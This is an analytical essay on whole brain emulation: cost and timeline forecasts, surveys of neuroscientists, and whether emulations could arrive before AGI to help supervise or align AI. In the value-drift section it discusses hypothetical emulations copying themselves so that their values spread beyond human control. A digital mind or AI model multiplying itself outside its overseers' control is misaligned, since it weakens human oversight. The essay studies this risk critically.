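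The mouse date also depends on how soon the first step, an accurate fly or fish model, is finished. If that takes until 2034, only about five years remain for a mouse emulation in the 2030s. After the fly brain map was completed in 2024, the McGovern Institute, a neuroscience institute at MIT, reported that researchers expected a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years. That would put it between the mid-2030s and about 2040. Since an emulation needs the connectome first, the 2040s look more likely for a mouse.

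Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage. Yet he expects the whole human emulation, which also needs recordings, molecular data and modelling, to cost tens of billions. His date therefore depends on mapping becoming much cheaper. If a project spent half of a $50 billion budget on the connectome, mapping would have to become four times cheaper. If costs grow with brain volume instead of the number of neurons, the map would cost about $240 billion at current prices and would have to become almost ten times cheaper.

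A fourfold fall in cost over twenty years is plausible. The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold between the first worm connectome in 1986 and recent zebrafish projects, or nearly fourfold per decade. But worms and zebrafish have tiny brains, and the trend may not apply to human tissue.

Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the complete mouse emulation would cost roughly three to ten times as much as the map. At that ratio, a human emulation would cost $300 billion to $1 trillion. The ratio could be much lower for a human, because modellers would already have worked out many of the rules in mice. Even so, his numbers seem to fit a cost of hundreds of billions better than tens of billions, unless mapping becomes much cheaper.

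Expansion microscopy is the most obvious way to cut the cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the price of scanning a human brain, with the AI model Claude helping on the calculations:

- At the speed of LICONN, the most detailed expansion method, one microscope would need about 900,000 years.
- Faster light microscopes already capture voxels 56 times as quickly, though at lower resolution. At that speed, the work would take about 16,000 microscope-years.
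- At up to $250,000 per microscope, finishing in a year would require about $4 billion of equipment.

The memo estimates that the same scan would cost around $100 billion with electron microscopes. Its lower figure depends on combining LICONN's detail with the faster microscopes' speed, which nobody has done for a whole brain. That figure also leaves out the cost of the 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers needed to process the tissue. If the project has to stain and image the brain several times to identify different proteins, the cost rises in proportion to the number of rounds.

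The memo includes the cost of learning how neurons change over hours and days, which most estimates leave out. It estimates about $100 million for a million laboratory measurements, or $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. At the high end, this research could cost more than the scan.

Zanichelli and colleagues give minimum budgets instead of a forecast. Their summary lists at least $10 million for an end-to-end worm project, $100 million for an insect-scale emulation, $1 billion for a mouse emulation and $10 billion for a human one. The phrase "in about a decade or more" appears beside the human project, but it seems to refer to when governments, philanthropists and companies might form a coalition to pay for it. A coalition formed in the mid-2030s would have little more than a decade to meet Schons's date. The report's executive summary, in *The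 State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, gives no date or price for a finished emulation of any animal.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute said that scientists estimate full zebrafish and fruit fly emulations could take three to eight years, with a human emulation "likely a few decades away". This does not independently support Schons, because the statement describes the report he led, and Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote that report, works at the institute. The institute also said scientists now believe human emulation is a matter of "when, not if", which is more confident than the neuroscientists in the survey were.

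### What neuroscientists and forecasters expect

The survey is the best evidence of what neuroscientists outside the small emulation community think. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran it between August and October 2024, mainly to learn how neuroscientists think the brain stores memories. They invited people who had published on the physical traces of memory and people listed in the booklets of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. The response rate was 12.1% among the memory researchers, whom they offered $75 each, and 7.3% among the conference group, whom they offered $20.

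They defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could distinguish its behaviour from the original's. They then asked by which year there would "have existed a whole brain emulation of at least one member" of each species. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
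|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each column is a median of individual answers, so the gap between 2075 and 2200 shows how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. However, 10.3% of respondents disagreed strongly with the majority and thought there was less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain.

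The date for a human emulation is also less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose the nearest of twelve options: every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Anyone who expected one between about 2110 and 2137 should have chosen 2125.

Schons's forecasts differ most clearly from the survey's for the near future. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish, with 100,000 neurons or more, could exist by 2034. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance of emulating even a worm by 2035. These forecasts could both turn out to be right, because the worm is unusually hard to record for its size and the survey included no questions about flies or fish. But if nobody has a convincing model of any small animal by the mid-2030s, Schons's later dates will lose most of their support.

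The respondents also doubted that anatomy would be enough. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could yield an emulation that accurately reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour, if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% if they had recordings from the same animal. Schons expects to combine data from many animals into a generic brain, so his plan does not depend on keeping an individual's memories.

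Forecasting platforms give intermediate dates with very wide ranges. The Metaculus median of 2073 comes from 173 forecasters, and Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) shows a range of January 2042 to 2207 for the same forecast. On that page, 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first way to reach human-level digital intelligence. Most of them must therefore expect other kinds of AI to arrive first, though not to lead to emulation soon afterwards. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 49 forecasters gave a 1.5% chance that human uploading will have happened by five years after AGI.

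*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites Sandberg's older median of 2064, which is close to the Metaculus date. Both are near the end of Schons's range if he adds twenty years. This agreement is only weak evidence, because Metaculus forecasters may have read Sandberg's work and started from his figure.

A play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38% in December 2025. That is more optimistic than Metaculus, but traders had staked so little that one person could have changed the probability substantially.

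### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. The survey's standard was a copy that behaves like the brain it came from, though some respondents commented that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear. Schons wants a convincing brain of the right species, which need not have any particular individual's memories. The low-fidelity group in Berkeley wanted a model that predicts behaviour and neural activity, whatever its internal mechanism.

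According to the strategy memo, the dates experts give are generally for simulating a brain for a few seconds, and Schons, too, probably has in mind a model that cannot learn. But he lists plasticity among the components any viable emulation must include. His stated goal is therefore more demanding than the memo suggests, though his computing estimates cover only the simplest neurons.

Assumptions about money matter at least as much. Dalrymple and Schons describe what researchers could achieve if someone paid for it, whereas the survey and Metaculus asked what will happen. Schons's estimate of three to eight years for a small animal depends on an investment of about $100 million. If that money takes five years to arrive, the emulation could be five years late even if he judged the science correctly. According to the memo, his dates are broadly right if AGI does not come first. It adds that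 spending on the scale of the AI industry, which it puts at hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring those dates forward considerably but is unlikely before AGI.

Who was asked, and when, biases the answers in different directions. Foresight chose its workshop participants, and Schons mostly consulted people who work on the relevant technologies. These people may be too optimistic about their own field, but they also know its latest results. The survey's respondents answered before Google released its PATHFINDER software. Schons found brain emulation "absurd" in 2023 and changed his mind after a year of research, partly because of PATHFINDER.

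Enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves into the survey, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The survey's first author took part in the Berkeley workshop, but respondents did not know they would be asked about emulation. The low response rate could still have biased the results. Most respondents were computational neuroscientists, and experimentalists might have given different dates.

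A reasonable reading is that Schons's dates assume a well-funded programme in which little goes wrong, while the survey records what neuroscientists expected in 2024 for a stricter goal. For a generic human emulation with realistic funding, the second half of this century seems a better guess than the late 2040s. None of the sources supports a much more precise estimate.

### Whether AI will shorten the schedule

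Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts these gains will multiply across the whole process. Brain emulation requires people to handle living and preserved tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can work. The process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which rely on skills that take years to learn in a laboratory. Equipment is expensive, and ethical constraints apply to research on human brain tissue. Scientists may also discover that a model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

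A simple formula shows what is at stake. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If a programme would take twenty years and AI makes half of the work 80 times faster, the programme still takes about ten years. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, it takes a little over two. Making AI even faster would hardly change either result, so the time saved depends mainly on how much of the work AI can speed up.

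The best evidence against Schons is PATHFINDER, an AI tool he cites himself. He reports that it reduces proofreading roughly 80-fold. Wellcome estimates that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. An 80-fold reduction in proofreading would lower the total from $7.2–21.3 billion to about $0.3–0.6 billion, making the project 25 to 38 times cheaper, because proofreading is the most expensive step. Measured against Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years, the reduction is closer to 28-fold, which would still lower the total to about $0.5–1 billion.

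The same figures also support him. After an 80-fold reduction, even free proofreading would cut the remaining total by less than half, because imaging would still cost $200–300 million. AI has less effect on imaging, which takes machines and time.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ranks the stages by how easily AI could speed them up. From easiest to hardest, they are analysing images, modelling a nervous system from its connectome, directing microscopes so that they need less light or fewer electrons, designing the microscopes, and managing their manufacture and repair. The discussion describes modelling as not far off. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main thing models lack is data, so better AI may not help much with modelling until laboratories have made more recordings.

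One participant says AI assistants could speed up the cycle of experiments. When a model doesn't match the animal, the fault may be in the simulation, the scan or the recording, and assistants could check all three at once. If none is wrong, the model may lack some biological process that nobody thought to measure. Finding it takes a deep understanding of the field and usually a new experiment.

Schons's point about chemistry and physics is weaker than it sounds. The strategy memo estimates that chemical preparation of a human brain would take at least several weeks. Imaging time would then depend mainly on how many microscopes a project can afford. Such physical limits explain delays of weeks or months, not twenty years. Projects spend most of their time raising money, inventing methods and finding out which measurements matter. The zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to record and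 scan one fish. AI that helped researchers choose better experiments could reduce the number of attempts, even if each still took as long.

His stronger argument is that nobody knows which biological details a model needs. Researchers have to find out by building models of small animals and comparing them with the real animals, and a mistake may show up only after months of laboratory work. AI will probably bring his dates forward if funding is available, but how far depends on how many rounds of building and comparing the work takes.

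## Whether emulation could arrive in time to matter for AGI

Foresight's interest in emulation began with a question about order: could researchers finish an emulation before AI developers build AGI, or at least soon afterwards? In its report on the 2023 workshop, the Foresight Institute describes the strategy as differential technology development, which means speeding up a protective technology relative to a dangerous one. The argument has four premises:

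1. AGI may arrive soon, and its developers may fail to align it with human values.
2. An emulation would have human values because it copies a human brain.
3. A concerted effort could make emulation arrive much earlier.
4. Aligned software minds would reduce the danger from unaligned AGI.

If all four are true, speeding up emulation could lower the risk. The report says the strategy is viable only if AGI timelines are not "ultra-short", an effort can significantly accelerate emulation, and doing so creates no new risks or ethical problems.

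The report suggests that emulations could help people supervise AI systems, provide feedback during AI training, and eventually work on the alignment problem themselves. These jobs need very different emulations. A model that reacts realistically for a few seconds might be enough to give feedback, but alignment research takes months of learning, which a model with fixed connections can't do.

The idea that emulations could help make AI safe is older than the workshops. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that a world with emulations might help people build safe AI, though that world would not itself be stable. On this view, emulations have to exist before the AI they are meant to make safe, even if they are useful only for a while.

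### How much time is left

The 2023 participants didn't agree on how long they had. In an informal poll on AGI dates, they leaned towards considering short timelines plausible, but the Foresight Institute published no percentages, so the poll results aren't enough to tell whether the first condition held even then. Participants also disagreed about whether there would be one dominant AGI or many. Their fears included misuse, human extinction and AI-driven totalitarian regimes. In her talk, Lisa Thiergart said she had cut her estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five, which would mean 2028.

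AI has advanced rapidly since the workshop, which makes the first condition harder to meet. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, so AGI would have to be about twenty years away for emulation to come first. AI could help with the second condition, but it will probably speed up its own development more, because emulation depends on laboratory work.

The most detailed case against the strategy is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and sees almost no overlap between those dates and the dates for emulation. The memo adds that Schons's date is for a generic brain, whereas the safety argument usually calls for a copy of someone people already trust, which would probably take longer.

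### Whether an emulation would keep human values

Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford defended the second premise at the 2024 workshop. According to Rao, she argued that a successful emulation would start with the values of a biological human, so nobody would have to specify them in advance. But she was concerned about value drift, the possibility that those values would change later.

Avramidou based this concern on natural selection. Emulations could copy themselves, and those that made more copies would become more common, along with the values that led them to do so. If only one of 1,000 emulations is willing to copy itself, and it and its copies each do so once a month, then after ten months there would be 1,024 willing emulations and 999 others. The majority would then have different values, even though no individual had changed its mind.

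Real emulations would need expensive hardware, so whoever controlled the hardware could slow or prevent this. Avramidou similarly said that drift depends on the environment, which people can shape. She wanted researchers to consider what incentives emulations would have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans. Market competition would be one such environment. Robin Hanson predicted at the 2023 workshop that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people, who may not have the best values.

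djbinder doubts that the copy would be accurate enough to begin with. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the original person after years of taking a drug. The memo suggests that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Enhancing an emulation until it was superintelligent would be a far bigger change than any drug, and its effects would be hard to interpret.

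Even a perfect copy might not be trustworthy, because no human has ever lived as software that others can copy, pause or edit. According to the memo, researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers could also inspect every neuron in an emulation, and people have thousands of years of experience with human behavior. Which system deserves more trust depends largely on how well AI alignment goes, and the safety case for emulation is strongest if alignment goes badly.

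### The low-fidelity shortcut

If high-fidelity emulation takes too long, a cruder model might be ready sooner. The 2024 workshop compared several approaches to aligned AGI in a table of benefits and risks. Rao gives many more entries than these:

| Approach | Hoped-for benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | Aligned because it copies a human; keeps people competitive with AI | Technical difficulty; may arrive after AGI; partial success may affect AGI development |
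| Low-fidelity emulation | Human-like AI that works with current technology; feasible even if AGI comes fairly soon | Too little data; may fail in unfamiliar situations; abuse of data on brains and behaviour |
| Enhanced human intelligence | Smarter people have a better chance of solving alignment | Faster unsafe AGI; concentrated power; value drift; harm to mental health |
| Prosocial AI | Makes AI both safer and more capable | AI that understands feelings without sharing them; developers may not adopt it |
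| Brain-like AGI | AI that is easier to interpret and control | The same research may speed up unaligned AGI |

The table lists only low-fidelity emulation as feasible within the shorter range of AGI timelines. Even this is uncertain, because the workshop estimated seven years for a human model in one place and twenty in another.

The low-fidelity shortcut also weakens the reason to expect an emulation to have human values. People might trust a high-fidelity emulation because the same processes produce its decisions and the person's. A low-fidelity model learns to predict behaviour and brain activity, and it could do so through different processes. It might then act like the person in situations its training data covers but differently in new ones, which is a familiar worry about ordinary AI. Alignment matters most in new situations, such as overseeing a superintelligence, for which no recordings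 of people exist.

These models would also be easy to modify with standard AI techniques, which the table lists as a benefit, but someone could use the same techniques to make a model more obedient or less scrupulous. The workshop's high-fidelity group considered its own approach safer, although it thought combining the two approaches could help. For example, developers could use recordings of neural activity and behaviour to correct errors in a high-fidelity emulation.

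### Side effects of the research

Emulation research could also bring AGI forward. The 2023 report mentions this fear and says there was no consensus about it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* presents the strongest version of the argument. It argues that a finished emulation would help humanity greatly, but a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would mainly give AI developers useful ideas about how brains work. It also argues that a typical project is much more likely to end in that range than to succeed.

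One reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees but considers mapping the wiring of whole brains beneficial. At the 2024 workshop, Andrew Payne said such maps could show how the brain's circuits encode social instincts and control learning, which might help people design safer AI. Researchers may not be able to learn this without also learning things that make AI more capable. Thiergart recommended treating some technical findings as confidential, but that would be difficult in a field that relies on shared datasets.

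djbinder thinks the effect is tiny, estimating that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The central calculation assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = 0.8 days

The 3% figure is a judgement based on the history of AI. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neural networks but, according to the memo, has had little influence on the major advances of recent years. In the memo's rare-breakthrough scenario, a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years would raise neuroscience's share to 10%, but the memo's highest estimate is still only about four days.

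These figures are for $100 million, though, and a human emulation would cost far more. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about 80 days. The programme would have to bring emulation forward by more than that for emulation to gain any time relative to AGI. This objection is weak if the programme saves years, but it matters if emulation will come after AGI anyway and the money saves only a few months.

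Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, told the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans that people can see them as conscious and owed moral concern. Copying a trusted person and putting the copies to work on AI safety could therefore wrong the copies. The memo leaves the moral status of emulations out of its assessment, so its case against the strategy does not depend on it.

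### Emulation after AGI

AGI might arrive first and then help researchers finish an emulation quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how quickly, assuming that a superintelligent AI does all the work that doesn't involve handling physical materials:

| Step | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
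| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |
| Total | 7–20 months | The steps have to happen mostly in sequence |

The total is the sum of the memo's ranges. The memo's most optimistic estimate is about six months, slightly less than the sum of the shortest times, and it says the work could easily take more than twelve. Its summary says "several years", which is longer than the total. The extra time could allow for failed attempts, or for tests on monkeys before anyone scans a human brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who later discovered that they had failed to label an important molecule could not label it and scan the same brain again.

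Finishing this fast would also require building about $10 billion of equipment. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably wouldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan. At about 100 bits per synapse, the wiring of a human brain amounts to roughly 2 petabytes of data, held in details about 15 nanometres across and spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. No known method can extract that much data from a living brain without damaging it. The author admits to not having looked hard for alternatives, so this conclusion is a reasonable guess.

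The schedule relies on a superintelligence to build the emulations, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that emulations will make superintelligence safe. If people don't yet trust that AI, they can't fully trust an emulation it has designed and tested, and if they do trust it, they have less need for the emulation. Using weaker and better understood AI would avoid the problem but take longer.

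### How many emulations, and at what price

Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation faces an "economic parity challenge". According to the Foresight Institute, he argued that the total cost of an emulation, including scanning the brain and running the model, must not exceed the cost of AGI. Otherwise employers would have no economic reason to choose emulated workers.

By the memo's figures, emulation fails this test badly. Its central estimate is that one emulation needs the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. The emulation could think at most about five times as fast as a person, because the chips have to synchronise after every simulated tenth of a millisecond. At that speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11. At ten times normal speed, they would have only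 10 microseconds, too few for the calculation alone.

An hour of emulated thought would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. An AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents.

The memo also estimates how many emulations the world's AI chips could run. It takes the chip numbers from the AI 2027 forecast, which expects the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026:

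- all chips: 40 million ÷ 20,000 = 2,000 emulations
- 1% of chips: 400,000 ÷ 20,000 = 20 emulations

The division is correct, but an emulation that can learn and keeps all its synapses would need the 37,500 to 62,500 chips calculated earlier. The same row would then read:

- all chips: about 640 to 1,070 emulations
- 1% of chips: about 6 to 11 emulations

These numbers are also approximate because the forecast counts chips by computing speed, while memory limits how many emulations could run. Newer chips with more memory relative to their speed would raise the totals. Even so, emulations would be scarce. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

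Cannell's test is the right one for emulations as a workforce, but it is less decisive for safety. Running 20 emulations all year at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $7 billion, a small share of the hundreds of billions of dollars the AI industry spends annually. Governments or AI companies might pay that for something they could get no other way, and Cannell said that costly uploads could be worth the investment if they ensured that AGI behaved as intended. But at five times human speed, 20 emulations would do roughly the work of 100 people, who would be much cheaper to hire, so emulations would have to offer something that human supervisors with good AI tools could not.

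Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, might reduce the price. The memo cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, while the memo's emulation needs 300 to 1,000 times more. The author thinks distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how beliefs develop over months or years. A distilled model would also lose much of what was supposed to make emulations trustworthy, since it would only imitate the copy of the brain.

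### Whether money spent now would help

djbinder sees one situation in which emulation might matter. Governments recognise the danger, agree on a global moratorium on more advanced AI, and keep it in place while researchers finish an emulation. Spending money before AGI then helps only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed shortly before the emulation was ready.

Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulation takes *T* months, and that earlier spending saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is approximately:

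*P* ≈ *h* · Δ · exp(−*hT*)

The saved time matters little if *h* is very small, because the moratorium lasts despite the delay, or if *h* is large, because the moratorium collapses long before the emulation is ready. It matters most when *h* equals 1/*T*, which gives *P* = Δ ÷ (2.718 × *T*). Under the memo's assumptions that emulation takes 12 months and that $100 million saves 0.3 months, *P* is at most 0.9%. The memo's final estimate is 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

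The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that the world could sustain a moratorium. It assumes that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying everything together:

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

By this calculation, spending $100 million on emulation now would reduce the risk by about three in a million. The memo concludes that this is probably not worth the money, but that spending $10 million might be, because the first few million dollars would likely save the most time.

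Nearly every number here is a guess, and the author calls the model deliberately very stylised. Raising the two 10% chances to 50% and 30% would make the result 15 times larger. The 0.3 months is the most questionable figure. The memo assumes that learning the rules of neural change requires AI close to AGI, so nobody can do it in advance. Yet it also estimates that a million measurements of such changes would cost about $100 million and might be enough if the rules are simple. If laboratories could make those measurements now and save three months, the benefit would be ten times larger. The author considers this the most valuable research to fund early but also the least likely to succeed, since almost nobody is working on it.

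The memo has received little scrutiny, drawing two comments on LessWrong. Seth Herd called it correct and important, and suggested the author explain how AI had been used. In reply, djbinder added a note saying the ideas were the author's own and the AI model Claude had written most of the appendices. The one-day estimate and the detailed chip calculations come from those appendices, so they deserve an independent check.

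### What defenders can still say

Supporters of the strategy can accept that emulation will probably come after AGI at current funding levels, but argue that the funding is the problem. djbinder agrees that spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring emulation meaningfully sooner. One billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the memo's estimate of the field's annual funding. But the field is tiny, and new laboratories and staff take years to become productive. According to the memo, large funding would bring almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. The case for it is therefore stronger if AGI is fifteen years away than if it is three, although people who expect AGI in three years have more reason to want an alternative.

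Defenders can also argue that the potential benefit justifies pursuing emulation even if success is unlikely. The discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* took place because its organiser thought Dalrymple's plan for human uploads seemed "huge if true". If AI developers can't align their systems, even a slow and expensive route to a trustworthy mind could be valuable, and governments might be more willing to maintain a moratorium if they expected it to produce one. The memo's calculation treats the moratorium as either happening or not, and leaves out the possibility that a credible plan for emulation could make one more likely.

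*Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that emulation looks a long way off but suggests that the neuroscience behind it could be useful much sooner, for example through brain-computer interfaces that help with alignment. It is sceptical that the same research would lead to more human-like AI. These earlier benefits are a good argument for some neuroscience, but they don't show that emulation is the right goal, because funders who want better interfaces can pay for those directly.

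The most persuasive defence of emulation is that it could be useful after the first years of AGI. People may one day want to preserve human minds in software, or consult emulations about what humans would value after thinking for a very long time. Participants in the 2024 workshop also hoped that emulation would keep people competitive with AI over the long term. The memo explicitly excludes such long-term uses, so its conclusions don't count against them. But these uses give much less reason to hurry, because researchers could probably finish the work faster and more cheaply once AGI exists.

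### From AI safety to science and medicine

Some of the people involved have changed their reasons for wanting emulation. Schons became interested because of the risks of AI and now emphasizes science and medicine more. Foresight's workshops moved in a similar direction, from a 2024 event with "Safe AI" in its title to a 2025 event called a neurotechnology workshop.

This change makes the case for emulation less dependent on AGI forecasts. An accurate fly model, or a mouse model good enough for testing psychiatric drugs, would help neuroscientists whether it arrived before or after AGI. Funders would still have to decide whether to pay for this research now or wait for AI to make it cheaper. Waiting could save a lot of money, but it would delay any resulting treatments for people with brain diseases.
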